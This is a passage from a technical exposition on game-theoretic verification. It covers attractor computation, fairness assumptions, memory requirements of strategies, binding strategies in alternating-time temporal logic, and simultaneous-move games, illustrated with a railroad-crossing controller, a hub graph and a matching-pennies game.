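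**Why the procedures work.** Let S be the final set of the growing procedure. From a state that joined S after the start, a coalition member moves to a successor that joined in an earlier round, and an outsider can only do the same. So the round number falls with each step until the token reaches the goal. From a state outside S, a member has no move into S and an outsider always has a move that avoids S, so the outsiders can keep the token away from the goal forever.

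The shrinking procedure ends with a set R. At every state in R where a coalition member moves, at least one move stays in R, and outsiders have no moves that leave R. The coalition can therefore keep the play in R. The procedure removes a state exactly when the other players can force a violation from it within some number of steps. These arguments use only memoryless strategies and also show that goals of both kinds are determined.

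**Fixed points.** The growing procedure finds the smallest set S that satisfies

S = goal ∪ Pre(C, S),

and the shrinking procedure finds the largest set R that satisfies

R = allowed ∩ Pre(C, R).

The words "smallest" and "largest" are necessary. For the train's goal of entering, the set of all four states also satisfies the first equation, although the train cannot force entry from q₀. The empty set always satisfies the second equation.

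Laroussinie and colleagues give a similar equation for goals of the form "p until r", which require r to hold at some position and p at every earlier one. We start with the states where r holds, and in each round we add only the states of Pre where p holds.

**Running time.** Computing Pre from scratch in every round can take time proportional to the number m of moves per round, and there can be as many rounds as states. The growing procedure is faster if we store, for each outsider's state, how many of its moves lead outside the current set. When a state joins, we look at the moves that lead to it. An outsider's state joins when its count falls to zero, and a member's state joins as soon as one of its moves leads into the set. We look at each move once, so the total time is proportional to m, which is nine for the crossing. *Generalised Reachability Games Revisited* (2025) gives the same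 bound and calls the final set by its common name, the attractor of the goal.

A nested formula requires one such calculation for each of its parts, so checking a formula of length ℓ takes time O(m·ℓ), as Alur and colleagues prove. In a turn-based game, m is at most the square of the number of states. But when players move simultaneously, m counts combinations of actions, so it may grow exponentially with the number of players, as Laroussinie and colleagues point out.

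### Assuming that the controller eventually grants

The train cannot force entry from q₀ because the controller may refuse forever. That may be too pessimistic if we expect the controller to grant a request at some point. We want to assume that the controller does not refuse forever, without limiting how long it may take. Deleting the deny and delay moves would instead force the controller to grant every request immediately. A limit of ten refusals would be arbitrary, and the states would have to keep count.

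We cannot express this assumption by cutting branches from the tree. After any history, the controller can still begin to grant requests, so every history can be extended to a play that satisfies the assumption. The plays that satisfy it therefore have the same tree as the set of all plays. They do not form a closed set, because a closed set with this tree would include every play, even the one in which the controller refuses forever.

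We must add the assumption as a separate condition on infinite plays, called a fairness condition. Usefully, such a condition rules out no history. According to van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, any sensible notion of fairness must let every finite run be extended to a fair one, a requirement they call feasibility.

In Alur and colleagues, a fairness constraint singles out certain moves of one player, in this case the controller's grant at q₁. The constraint is enabled whenever such a move is available, and taken whenever the token moves accordingly. For the crossing, it is enabled when the token is at q₁ and taken when the token goes from q₁ to q₂. A play is

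- weakly fair if there are infinitely many positions at which the constraint is not enabled, or infinitely many at which it is taken;
- strongly fair if there are only finitely many positions at which the constraint is enabled, or infinitely many at which it is taken.

Weak fairness thus rules out a controller that stops granting even though, from some point on, it could always grant. Strong fairness also rules out a controller that stops granting even though it could grant infinitely often. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call granting "perpetually" enabled in the first case and "relentlessly" enabled in the second.

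| Play | Grant available | Grant taken | Weakly fair | Strongly fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ q₀ q₀ … | never | never | yes | yes |
| q₀ q₁ q₁ q₁ … | at every position but the first | never | no | no |
| q₀ q₁ q₀ q₁ … | at every second position | never | yes | no |
| q₀ q₁ q₂ q₀ q₁ q₂ … | at every third position | every time | yes | yes |

In the play that alternates between q₀ and q₁, each denial sends the token back to q₀, where the controller has nothing to grant, so the play is weakly fair. It is not strongly fair, because the train makes infinitely many requests and the controller grants none of them.

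If we assume strong fairness, the train can force entry from q₀ by always requesting and always entering. Suppose a play agrees with this strategy but never reaches q₃. Then it never visits q₂, since the train would enter from there. The token therefore moves only between q₀ and q₁, and it is at q₁ infinitely often because the train leaves q₀ at once. The controller never grants, so the play is not strongly fair.

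Weak fairness does not let the train force entry. If the controller denies every request, then whatever the train does, the play visits q₀ infinitely often. The play is therefore weakly fair, but it never reaches q₃. Alur and colleagues give the example q₀ q₁ q₀ q₁ …, which the train can avoid by staying at q₀, but then it doesn't enter either. Without the deny move, the controller could only grant or delay requests, and a train that was never granted entry would wait at q₁ forever. That play is not weakly fair, so the train could then force entry under weak fairness too.

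The definition also restricts a player with a fairness constraint to strategies whose outcomes all satisfy it. Under weak fairness, the controller can therefore keep the train out by always denying but not by always delaying. Under strong fairness, it can't keep the train out.

Even under strong fairness there is no deadline, because for every n the controller can refuse n times before the first grant and still be fair. The bound from König's lemma does not apply, because the fair plays among the outcomes need not form a closed set. Van Glabbeek and Höfner also warn that such a guarantee is conditional and that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair.

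### Fairness as part of the goal

The definition of forcing can stay as it is if we change the goal. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Quantitative Games*, attach strong fairness to single moves, such as the one from q₁ to q₂. If a player's opponent has to be fair, the player wins every play that meets the original goal or is unfair. If the player has to be fair, a winning play must meet the goal and be fair as well. For the train, this gives the formula

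⟨⟨train⟩⟩((G F request → G F grant) → F in),

where "request" is true at q₁ and "in" at q₃. The formula is true at q₀.

The growing procedure now needs another rule. We again start with {q₃} and add q₂. We may then add q₁, even though the controller can refuse there, because the fair move leads to q₂ and the train can ask again after a refusal. Finally we add q₀. But suppose q₁ also had a move to a siding that the train could never leave. The controller could make this move at the first request, and the play would be strongly fair because it visits q₁ only once. So before we add q₁, we have to check that none of its moves leads to a state from which the train can no longer succeed. This check requires running the growing procedure inside a shrinking one.

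The calculation becomes harder with many fairness constraints of the general kind. For w weak constraints, Alur and colleagues give a running time of O(m²·w³·ℓ). For strong constraints, their bound grows exponentially with w, and they show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Strong fairness for single moves requires much less computation. Anand and colleagues report that it adds almost nothing to the computation needed to solve several standard kinds of games.

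This kind of fairness is closely related to chance. Suppose the controller granted each request at random with the same positive probability p. The probability of n refusals in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows, so a train that kept asking would enter with probability 1. The fairness assumption leads to the same conclusion without requiring a value for p.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems*, describe fairness as a middle ground between a hostile opponent and a random one. They note that on finite graphs, a player can win against a fair opponent from exactly the states from which it can win with probability 1 against a random one. This holds for every goal expressible in temporal logic formulas like those above. With a continuum of states, every individual successor may have probability zero, so they require fairness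 for small regions instead of individual states. A player that can win against an opponent who is fair in this sense can also win with probability 1 against a random one. The converse may fail, because with a continuum of states, winning against a random opponent can depend on how likely the different successors are.

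## A player who must keep visiting two places: what memory adds

At the railroad crossing, memoryless strategies were enough both for reaching a goal and for staying inside a set of states. They are not enough when a player has to do two things in turn, as a game with one player and three states shows. From a hub h, the player moves to a place l on the left or a place r on the right, and both lead straight back to h. The goal is to visit both places infinitely often, written G F l ∧ G F r. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) uses the same graph to show that combining two simple goals may require memory.

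A memoryless strategy makes the same choice at every visit to h, so there are only two of them. Nobody else moves, and each therefore allows a single play from h:

- always l: h l h l …, or (hl)^ω for short, where ω means "repeated forever";
- always r: (hr)^ω.

Each play misses one of the two places entirely. With one bit of memory to record which place comes next, a player can alternate between them and produce (hlhr)^ω, which meets the goal.

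A player without memory could also toss a coin at every visit to h, and would then visit both places infinitely often with probability 1. But the play (hl)^ω would still be possible, so coin tossing does not force the goal in the sense used here.

### A strategy as a machine

A finite-memory strategy for player i is a strategy that a machine with the following parts can carry out:

- a finite set M of memory states, one of which is the initial state m₀;
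- an update rule M × R → M, which gives the new memory state after each move of the token;
- a choice rule M × Qᵢ → Q, where Qᵢ is the set of states that player i owns. It picks a successor of the current state.

The machine starts in m₀ and updates its memory after every player's move. On player i's turn, the choice rule uses only the current state and the current memory state. To find σᵢ(h) for a history h, we run the machine along h and then apply the choice rule. A machine with one memory state implements a memoryless strategy.

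For the hub, two memory states are enough. We can call them "left" and "right", after the place that comes next.

| Memory | Choice at h | New memory after h → l | New memory after h → r |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | l | right | left |
| right | r | right | left |

At l and r the only choice is h, and the move back to h leaves the memory unchanged. If the machine starts in "left", state and memory go through the cycle

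(h, left), (l, right), (h, right), (r, left)

and then return to (h, left).

Randour calls this kind of machine a Mealy machine and notes that it has several variants. In some, the machine reads only labels on the moves, not the moves themselves. The amount of memory a player needs to achieve a goal can depend on the variant.

### Finite memory makes the play repeat

In a game with finitely many states, if every player uses a finite-memory strategy, the resulting play consists of a finite beginning u followed by a finite cycle v repeated forever, written u v^ω.

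*Proof.* Let a configuration consist of the current state and the memory state of every player's machine. With n players there are at most K = |Q| · |M₁| · … · |Mₙ| configurations, and each one determines the next. Among the first K + 1 positions of the play, two must have the same configuration. From the second of them on, the play repeats whatever happened between the two. ∎

The hub game and its machine have 3 · 2 = 6 configurations, and the play passes through four of them.

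Conversely, finite memory suffices for any play of the form u v^ω. Each player can use a machine that tracks the position within u and v, which takes |u| + |v| memory states. Players with finite memory can therefore produce exactly the plays that eventually repeat. There are only countably many of these, whereas the plays from h correspond to all infinite sequences of lefts and rights, so finite machines cannot produce most plays from h.

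One of them visits l once, then r, then l twice, then r, then l three times, and so on:

h l h r h l h l h r h l h l h l h r …

If a play u v^ω keeps returning to r, the cycle v contains r, so once u ends the token visits r at least once per cycle. Here the gaps between visits to r grow without limit, so the player has to count higher and higher, and no fixed number of memory states is enough.

If only a coalition C uses machines, many plays may remain possible, but a finite graph still describes them all. Each node combines a state of the game with a memory state for each member of C, and we delete the moves that the members' machines rule out, as in the three-player game. The infinite paths through this graph, with the memory states erased, are the outcome set. We can then check whether the coalition's strategy forces a goal by looking for a path that violates the goal.

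### Forcing particular plays and meeting goals

The play with the growing runs of l and the play (hlhr)^ω each visit the two places infinitely often, so a player who only wants to meet the goal can ignore the first and use the second. We therefore have to separate two questions about memory: which sets of plays a coalition can force with a given kind of strategy, and which goals it can meet.

For the first question, each increase in memory matters. The player at the hub can force two single plays with memoryless strategies, countably many with finite memory, and all of them with unlimited memory. For the second question, more memory helps only if every strategy that meets the goal needs it. Finite memory is as good as unlimited memory for visiting both places infinitely often, and even for visiting l a million times between any two visits to r.

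Some goals do require unlimited memory. Suppose the player wants to visit r infinitely often while the share of visits that go to r approaches zero. The growing runs of l achieve this, since the first n visits to r come with n(n + 1)/2 visits to l. A finite machine that keeps returning to r ends up in a cycle, where the share of visits to r is fixed and positive. With more memory states the player can make this share smaller, but never zero.

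### Why some goals need no memory

For the goal "infinitely often p", we can combine the two procedures from the crossing. We start with all the states where p holds and compute the set of states from which the coalition can force a visit to one of them. We then drop every p-state from which the coalition cannot ensure that the next state is in this set, recompute the set for the remaining p-states, and repeat until no more are dropped. Within the final set, the coalition moves closer to a remaining p-state at each step, and from such a p-state it moves back into the set. The right move depends only on the current state, so the coalition needs no memory. The number of rounds is at most the number of states, so the running time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of moves.

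At the hub, the player can therefore meet either half of the goal without memory, but needs memory to meet both. Randour describes a theorem by Gimbert and Zielonka that explains the difference by characterising the goals for which neither side needs memory in any finite game. One of its conditions, selectivity, requires that interleaving pieces of two plays never produces a play better than both. The hub goal violates this condition, because (hlhr)^ω interleaves (hl)^ω and (hr)^ω and meets the goal, while neither of those plays does.

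The theorem has a corollary that is easier to use. If each side needs no memory in every finite game where it moves alone, neither needs any when they play against each other. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (2026) studies goals that depend on the colours of the states and are unaffected by any finite beginning of the play. With finitely many colours, neither side needs memory for such a goal exactly when the goal is given by a kind of parity condition.

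An ordinary parity condition assigns a number to each move or state, and a play satisfies it if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The generalised version assigns numbers to pairs of colours. Parity games are important here because they can encode every regular goal and, as *Lasso Games* (2026) recalls, neither side needs memory in them.

### Finite memory for every regular goal

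A goal is regular if a finite machine can read the play and a parity condition on the machine's moves decides whether the play meets the goal. All goals written with X, G, F and "until" are regular. For the hub goal, the machine waits for l, then for r, then for l again, and so on. A move that completes a round of l and then r gets the number 2, and every other move gets 1. The highest number that occurs infinitely often is 2 if the play completes infinitely many rounds, and 1 if the machine ends up waiting forever for one of the places.

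In general, we can run the tracking machine alongside the game and treat each pair of a game state and a machine state as one state of a larger game. The goal in the larger game is a parity condition, so the side that can force its goal can do so without memory. In the original game, that side can use the tracking machine as its memory.

So for every regular goal in a finite game with perfect information, either the coalition can force the goal or its opponents can force the complement, and finite memory suffices in both cases. *Transition-based vs stated-based acceptance for automata over infinite words* (2025) credits the finite-memory result to Büchi and Landweber in 1969 and to Gurevich and Harrington in 1982. Each member of a coalition can run its own copy of the same machine, because everyone sees every move. With hidden information this no longer works, and a coalition may need memory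 even to reach a single state.

The same work reports a converse, which Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove proved in 2023. If finite machines suffice for both sides in every game with a given goal, including games with infinitely many states, then the goal is regular. The converse fails if only finite games are considered, because memoryless strategies suffice there for keeping a long-run average above some value, and such a goal is generally not regular.

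*The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (2025) defines the memory of a goal as the smallest k such that, in every game with this goal, a player who can win can do so with k memory states. Casares and Ohlmann found a method for computing this number for any regular goal.

A player who must visit each of k sets infinitely often needs at most k memory states. Let W be the set of states from which the player can meet the whole goal. From any state in W, the player can reach each of the k sets without leaving W, so the player can pursue the sets in a fixed order, using one memory state for each. Some games require all k memory states. If a hub leads to k places that must all be visited, each memory state allows only one choice at the hub, so a player with fewer than k memory states would miss at least one place.

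### Visiting every target once

A player who must visit each of k sets at least once can need far more memory than one who must keep visiting them all. Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalised Reachability Games* that the player may need 2^k − 1 memory states and never needs more. The player has to remember which sets the play has already visited, and there are 2^k possibilities. The case where it has visited all of them needs no memory state, because nothing remains to be done.

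For k = 2 the bound is 3, and a slightly larger hub game reaches it. At h, the player now has three options:

- hand the token to an opponent, who sends it through l or r and back to h;
- move to a second left place l′, where the token stays forever;
- move to a second right place r′, where the token also stays forever.

The player wants the token to visit at least one place on each side. At first the player must hand the token to the opponent, since l′ and r′ would each leave one side unvisited. If the token comes back through l, the player must move to r′, because the opponent could keep choosing l. If it comes back through r, the player must move to l′. These three histories require three different moves at h, so the player needs at least three memory states.

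If the goal were to visit both sides infinitely often, a player who could achieve it at all could do so by aiming for each side in a fixed rotation. A visit out of turn would do no harm, because there would be another. When the player has only a limited number of opportunities, a wasted visit may lose the game, so the player has to keep track of what the opponent has already done.

The opponent who tries to leave some target unvisited needs less memory. A strategy that succeeds after certain targets have been visited also succeeds when only some of them have, so the opponent only has to distinguish between sets of visited targets when neither contains the other. With k targets, there can be at most C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) sets such that none contains another, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of k. Bose and colleagues prove that this bound is also exact. For six targets it is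 20, compared with 63 for the player who wants to visit them all.

These numbers depend on large targets. Neider (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets*, studies targets of at most two states each. In a simple case, the blocking player needs one bit of memory. The visiting player first moves the token to one of two targets, and the blocking player then has to send it to one of them too. The blocking player must remember which target was already visited and choose that one.

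Earlier authors had found a game of this kind in which the blocker needs four memory states, and asked whether four are always enough. Fijalkow had conjectured that two are enough if the graph has no cycles apart from loops at final states. Neider shows that neither is true, using games found by computer search. In the game without cycles, the visiting player can take three routes to a junction, which visit targets 1 and 3, targets 2 and 3, or targets 2 and 4. The visiting player then chooses which of two decisions the blocker will face. One depends on whether target 4 has been visited, the other on whether target 2 has. Neither has been visited after the first route, only target 2 after the second, and both after the third. The blocker has to be ready for either decision, so it needs three memory states. Two other games, which have cycles, require five and six.

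If some fixed number of memory states were always enough for the blocker, we could decide who wins by guessing a machine of that size and checking whether it works. Without such a bound, the exact difficulty for targets of two states remains open.

### What it costs to decide

The table lists how many memory states a player may need to meet a goal, and how hard it is to find out whether the player can meet it.

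| Goal | Memory states that suffice | Cost of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| reach p, or always p | 1 | linear in the number of moves |
| infinitely often p | 1 | at most states times moves |
| parity condition | 1 | quasipolynomial |
| each of k sets infinitely often | k | polynomial |
| each of k sets at least once | 2^k − 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| any formula with X, G, F and "until" | finite, depending on the formula | complete for doubly exponential time |

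For parity games, Calude, Stephan and colleagues showed that time O(n^(log d + 6)) is enough for n states and d different numbers. This bound is quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically. Researchers already knew that the problem lies in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a short proof. In 2026 an OpenAI model produced quasipolynomial algorithms for two related kinds of games (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). These are mean-payoff games, where a player wants a high long-run average, and stochastic games, where chance makes some of the moves.

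Deciding whether a player can force one visit to each of k sets is hard because the game can encode a logical formula whose variables the two players set in turn. For each variable, one of them sends the token through "true" or "false", and each target contains the choices that would satisfy one part of the formula. Bose and colleagues use this construction to show that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every target has three states. It is NP-complete if the player who wants to visit the targets makes all the moves. It can be solved in polynomial time if the opponent makes all the moves, or if every target is a single state.

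The last row of the table gives a result by Alur and colleagues for formulas in which any combination of temporal operators may follow a coalition quantifier. In the basic logic, only one operator may follow each quantifier, as in ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F l. Memoryless strategies are enough for these basic formulas in games with perfect information, as Laroussinie notes in a 2010 survey. They are not enough for ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(F l ∧ F r), which is true at the hub h only because the player may choose differently on the second visit.

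### Whether a strategy stays in force

So far, a strategy has been a plan for the entire play. When coalition formulas are nested, it matters whether a player who has chosen a strategy must keep to it.

Take one player and two states. At q the player can stay or move to e, and the token can never leave e. Let p be true at e and false at q. Consider the claim that the player can ensure that always p is false and the player can make p true next:

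⟨⟨1⟩⟩G(¬p ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p).

Under the definitions used so far, the claim is true at q. The player chooses to stay at q forever, which keeps p false. The token is then always at q, from which the player can move to e. The inner quantifier ranges over all of the player's strategies again, including those that depart from the plan to stay.

If the first strategy is binding, the claim is false. The player can keep p false only by staying forever, and a player who is bound to stay cannot make p true next. In terms of outcome sets, the strategy allows only the play q q q …, and no position in this play comes just before a visit to e. The first reading adds a fact about the game, namely that another move was available.

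Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga discuss a similar example about access to a shared resource in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*. An agent can ensure that it will always be able to take the resource, but only by never taking it. They use the shorter formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p because in their game the agent permanently loses the resource one step after taking it. In the game with q and e, the shorter formula would be true even with binding strategies, because the player could move to e at once and p would be true at every later position.

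To make a coalition's joint strategy binding, we delete all the moves it rules out and evaluate the rest of the formula in the game that remains. If the strategy uses memory, we first unfold the game into its tree of histories, since the same state may need different moves at different times. Players outside the coalition can still choose freely, but its members have no choices left, so a later quantifier over their strategies has no effect.

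Memory then makes a difference even when only one temporal operator follows each quantifier. At the hub, consider

⟨⟨1⟩⟩X(l ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X r).

It means that the player can go to l in such a way that the token is certain to be at r two steps later. This is false with revocable strategies, because the player could go to l again after returning to h. It is also false with binding memoryless strategies, because the player would have to go to l every time. It is true with a binding strategy that has one bit of memory.

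We could also make it true for memoryless strategies by splitting h into two copies, one for each place the token can come from. The player would have the same options as before, but a memoryless strategy could now prescribe a different move at each copy. Ågotnes and colleagues use this kind of split to show that formulas about binding memoryless strategies can distinguish games that ordinary coalition formulas cannot.

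Binding strategies also make formulas harder to check. In the ordinary logic, we can work out the inner formula once for each state and reuse the result. With binding strategies, its truth also depends on which strategy the coalition chose earlier. For memoryless strategies, and for formulas in which negation stands only in front of basic properties such as p, Ågotnes and colleagues show that checking is NP-hard. They also show that a polynomial-time procedure could do it if it were given the answers to NP problems along the way.

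### Strategies that stay until the formula replaces them

Sometimes one player should be able to re-plan while another keeps to its strategy. Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, study a logic that allows this. A strategy context is the set of strategies currently in force. ⟨·C·⟩ is an existential quantifier over new strategies for the members of C. These replace any they already had, while all other strategies in the context remain. Another operator releases players from their strategies without giving them new ones.

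Both readings of the claim about q and e can then be written in the same logic:

- ⟨·1·⟩G(¬p ∧ ⟨·1·⟩X p) is true at q, since the inner quantifier lets the player replace the plan to stay;
- ⟨·1·⟩G(¬p ∧ ⟨·∅·⟩X p) is false at q, since the inner quantifier changes nothing and the plan to stay remains in force.

Laroussinie's survey motivates such a logic with the example of a server and several clients. The server should follow one strategy under which each client can get its requests granted by its own efforts. The ordinary quantifiers cannot express this. If we write ⟨⟨server⟩⟩G(request → ⟨⟨client⟩⟩F grant) for each client, the inner quantifier discards the server's strategy, so the client would have to succeed even against a hostile server. If we include the server in the inner coalition, it may use a different strategy for each client. If we put the server and all the clients into one coalition,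 we assume that the clients cooperate. With ⟨·client·⟩ as the inner quantifier, every client relies on the same server strategy and on no other player.

Laroussinie and Markey prove that checking a formula with k nested strategy quantifiers is complete for k-fold exponential time, where the running time is a tower of k exponentials. If all strategies must be memoryless, the problem is only PSPACE-complete, because a program can write each strategy down as a short table, test it and erase it. But the same restriction makes it undecidable whether a formula is true in at least one turn-based game, even for games with two players. An algorithm can decide this when strategies may use memory.

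## Two switches set at the same moment: why players must choose actions

In the games so far, only one player at a time had a choice. In many systems, several players choose at once. For example, two components of a computer may update their variables in the same clock cycle, so neither can base its update on the other's. Alur and colleagues study such simultaneous moves with a system of two Boolean variables, which we can picture as switches.

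Player 1 operates switch x and player 2 operates switch y. We write the state as two digits, x before y, so 10 means that x is on and y is off. Player 1 can turn x on but never off again. Player 2 can set y either way at every step. Both switches start off, so the initial state is 00.

In the independent version of the game, player 2 has to set y without knowing what player 1 is doing to x in the same step. The next state from 00 is as follows.

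| | y off | y on |
|---|---|---|
| x stays off | 00 | 01 |
| x goes on | 10 | 11 |

In the reactive version, the new value of y may depend on the new value of x. This gives player 2 two more options.

| | y off | y on | y same as x | y opposite of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x stays off | 00 | 01 | 00 | 01 |
| x goes on | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 |

The two versions have the same plays. All four states can follow 00 or 01, and only 10 and 11 can follow 10 or 11. But as Alur and colleagues point out, player 2 can keep the switches equal forever only in the reactive version. If player 2 always chooses "same as x" there, every outcome from 00 either stays at 00 or moves to 11 and remains there. In the independent version, whatever value player 2 gives y in the first step, player 1 may give x the other one. So ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G(x = y) is true at 00 in the reactive version and false in the independent one.

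In the independent version, player 2 can still always set y to the current value of x. Since x changes at most once, the switches then differ at no more than one position of the play, and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F G(x = y) is true at 00 in both versions.

### Choosing an action

In a turn-based game, a strategy picks the next state. Player 2 cannot do that here. It can turn y on, but whether the token moves from 00 to 01 or to 11 depends on player 1. If both players picked the next state, they might pick different ones.

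The 2002 version of alternating-time temporal logic solves this by letting players choose actions. A simultaneous-move game has

- a finite, non-empty set N of players and a non-empty set Q of states;
- for each player i and each state q, a finite, non-empty set Actᵢ(q) of actions;
- a function δ that gives the next state δ(q, α) for every action profile α at q, where an action profile consists of one action for each player.

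*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) uses essentially this definition. A play is still an infinite sequence of states in which some action profile leads from each state to the next. A turn-based game is the special case where, at every state, at most one player has more than one action.

A strategy σᵢ now maps each history to an action that player i has at its last state. A play λ agrees with a joint strategy σ_C if, for every position k, there is an action profile α at λ[k] such that

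αᵢ = σᵢ(λ[0, k]) for every i in C, and δ(λ[k], α) = λ[k+1].

The outcome set is again the set of plays from q that agree with σ_C. The definition requires one profile that fits all members, which is a stronger condition than requiring a separate profile for each member.

The operator Pre also applies here, with joint actions in place of single moves. To find the states from which player 2 can keep the switches equal, we run the shrinking procedure from {00, 11}. In the reactive version, Pre(player 2, {00, 11}) contains all four states, so the procedure removes nothing. In the independent version, this set contains only 10 and 11, where x can no longer change, so the procedure removes 00 and leaves {11}.

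### Choosing a set of states

In the 1997 version, each player chooses a set of states. The rules guarantee that these sets have exactly one state in common, and the token moves to that state. For instance, turning y on from 00 means choosing the set {01, 11}.

In *Alternating Refinement Relations*, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues write out a two-variable system in this form. At 00, player 1 chooses between {00, 01} and {10, 11}, and player 2 between {00, 10} and {01, 11}. If x stays off and y goes on, the players have chosen {00, 01} and {01, 11}, and the token moves to 01, the only state in both sets. A set may contain states that cannot come next. Once x is on it stays on, so player 1's only set at 10 is {10, 11}. Player 2 may still choose {00, 10} there, even though the token cannot move to 00.

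The reactive version fits this form too. We give player 2 the additional sets {00, 11} for "same" and {01, 10} for "opposite". Each shares exactly one state with each of player 1's sets.

A strategy in this model maps each history to one of the sets available to the player, and a play agrees with σ_C if the next state always lies in the set that each member of C has chosen. To translate a set-based game into one with actions, we treat each set as an action and let δ return the one state that the chosen sets share. This translation keeps the same states, but translating in the other direction may require changing them.

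### A matching game

At state s, two players each choose heads or tails. If they choose the same side, the token moves to m, and otherwise it moves to d. Once the token reaches m or d, it stays there forever, so there are only two plays from s, which we also call m and d.

| | player 2: heads | player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| player 1: heads | m | d |
| player 1: tails | d | m |

Each player has two strategies, and all four have the same outcome set, {m, d}. But if both players choose heads, their joint outcome set is {m}. The intersection identity from the three-player game therefore fails:

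out(s, σ_{1,2}) = {m}, while out(s, σ₁) ∩ out(s, σ₂) = {m, d}.

One inclusion always holds, because a profile that fits the whole coalition fits each member. The reverse inclusion fails here. The play d agrees with player 1's heads only if player 2 chose tails, and with player 2's heads only if player 1 chose tails, so no single profile makes d agree with both players' heads.

Superadditivity still holds here, but its converse fails. In a turn-based game, any set that a coalition can force is an intersection of sets that its members can force. Here the two players can force {m} by coordinating, but each alone can force only {m, d}, so {m} is not an intersection of sets that they can force individually.

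### Why the set-based game needs more states

We cannot write the matching game in set-based form with the same states. Suppose that m and d are the only possible successors of s, and ignore all other states in the players' sets. If player 1 has the set {m}, then every set of player 2 must contain m. Since d is also possible, player 1 must have a set without m, which can only be {d}. Player 1 then decides the result alone. The same happens if player 1 has the set {d}. In the remaining case, all of player 1's sets are {m, d}, so all of player 2's sets must be single states, and player 2 decides the result alone, which neither player can do in the matching game.

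The solution is to split the final states according to how the players got there. Laroussinie and colleagues give a set-based version with four of them, which we can call hh, tt, ht and th, with player 1's choice first:

- player 1 chooses {hh, ht} or {th, tt};
- player 2 chooses {hh, th} or {ht, tt}.

Heads and tails now give different sets, and if both players choose heads, the intersection of their sets is {hh}. If we merge hh with tt to get m, and ht with th to get d, all four sets become {m, d}.

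In a set-based game the intersection identity always holds, because a play agrees with σ_C if every next state lies in every member's set, and we can check this for each member separately. The model avoids the failure by keeping two states separate when merging them would hide who chose what.

We can write a step of a game in set-based form without adding states if and only if, for each successor t, the profiles that lead to t form a block. This means that each player i has a set Bᵢ of actions such that a profile leads to t exactly when every player i's action is in Bᵢ.

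*Proof.* In a set-based game, a profile leads to t exactly when every player's set contains t, so the profiles form a block. Conversely, suppose that they form a block for every successor. Represent each action by the set of successors that it leaves open, and take any profile α. If t lies in the sets of all the actions αᵢ, then each αᵢ occurs in some profile that leads to t, so αᵢ is in Bᵢ. Hence α itself leads to t. The sets therefore have only δ(q, α) in common. ∎

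In the matching game, the two profiles that lead to m lie on a diagonal of the table, so they do not form a block. In the reactive switch game, the two cells that lead to state 00 are in the same row and do form a block. The intersection identity holds exactly when the profiles leading to each state form a block. If two profiles lead to t but some mixture of them leads elsewhere, then t lies in the outcome set of each action in the mixture but not in their joint outcome set.

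Laroussinie and colleagues give a translation that works for every game with actions. Each new state stores the old state, the state before it and the action profile the players used. The translation takes cubic time if a table lists the next state for every profile. They show that the two games are alternating-bisimilar, which means that corresponding states have the same basic properties and that any coalition can match a joint action in one game with a joint action in the other. Every state that can follow the matching action corresponds to one that can follow the original action.

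Converting sets to a table may take exponential time, since n players with two sets each have 2ⁿ combinations. The sets can be a much shorter description than the table, but formulas are then harder to check. Checking a formula with coalition quantifiers takes polynomial time in the size of the table. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that, for games described by sets, the same problem is complete for polynomial time with access to answers to NP problems.

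### Forcing a result and being unable to prevent it

Let p be true at m and false at d. Player 1 cannot force p in the next step, because player 2 may choose the other side. Player 2 cannot force ¬p, because player 1 may choose the same side. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬p are both false at s. Alur and colleagues make this point with a game that has four final states.

In a turn-based game, one of the two formulas would have to be true. With simultaneous moves, we need to distinguish two notions of power, for which game theorists use Greek letters:

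- C is α-effective for W if it can force W in the sense used so far;
- C is β-effective for W if, for every joint strategy of the others, some joint strategy of C brings the play into W.

β-effectiveness is the weaker of the two. It means that the others cannot force the complement of W, so they are unable to prevent W.

| Non-empty set | Each player alone | Both players together |
|---|---|---|
| {m} | β only | α and β |
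| {d} | β only | α and β |
| {m, d} | α and β | α and β |

Neither player alone can force {m} or its complement, so each has full inability over {m}. In the majority example, a single player had full inability because the other two had full control, but here neither player has control.

β-effectiveness is also a poor basis for combining powers. Player 1 is β-effective for {m} and player 2 is β-effective for {d}, but the two together cannot bring about both. Superadditivity fails because each player's ability depends on knowing the other's choice, and they cannot both choose second.

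The same distinction explains the two switches. At 00 in the independent version, player 2 is β-effective for keeping x and y equal, because if it knew player 1's strategy, it could work out from each history whether x was about to change, and change y at the same time. Player 2 is α-effective only in the reactive version, because in the independent version no single strategy succeeds against all of player 1's strategies.

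Player 1 has the same outcome sets in both versions, because corresponding rows of the two tables contain the same states. It cannot force the switches to differ in either version. Player 2 can prevent a difference in the reactive version but not in the independent one, so what player 1 can force does not determine what player 2 can force.

#### When one of two named players must succeed

*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) shows that a two-player game played in a single step is determined exactly when, for every set of results, player 1 can force the set or player 2 can force its complement. It also warns against replacing "player 1" and "player 2" in this condition with "one of the players". The following game shows the difference. Player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column.

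| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | X | Y | Z |
| row 2 | Y | Z | X |

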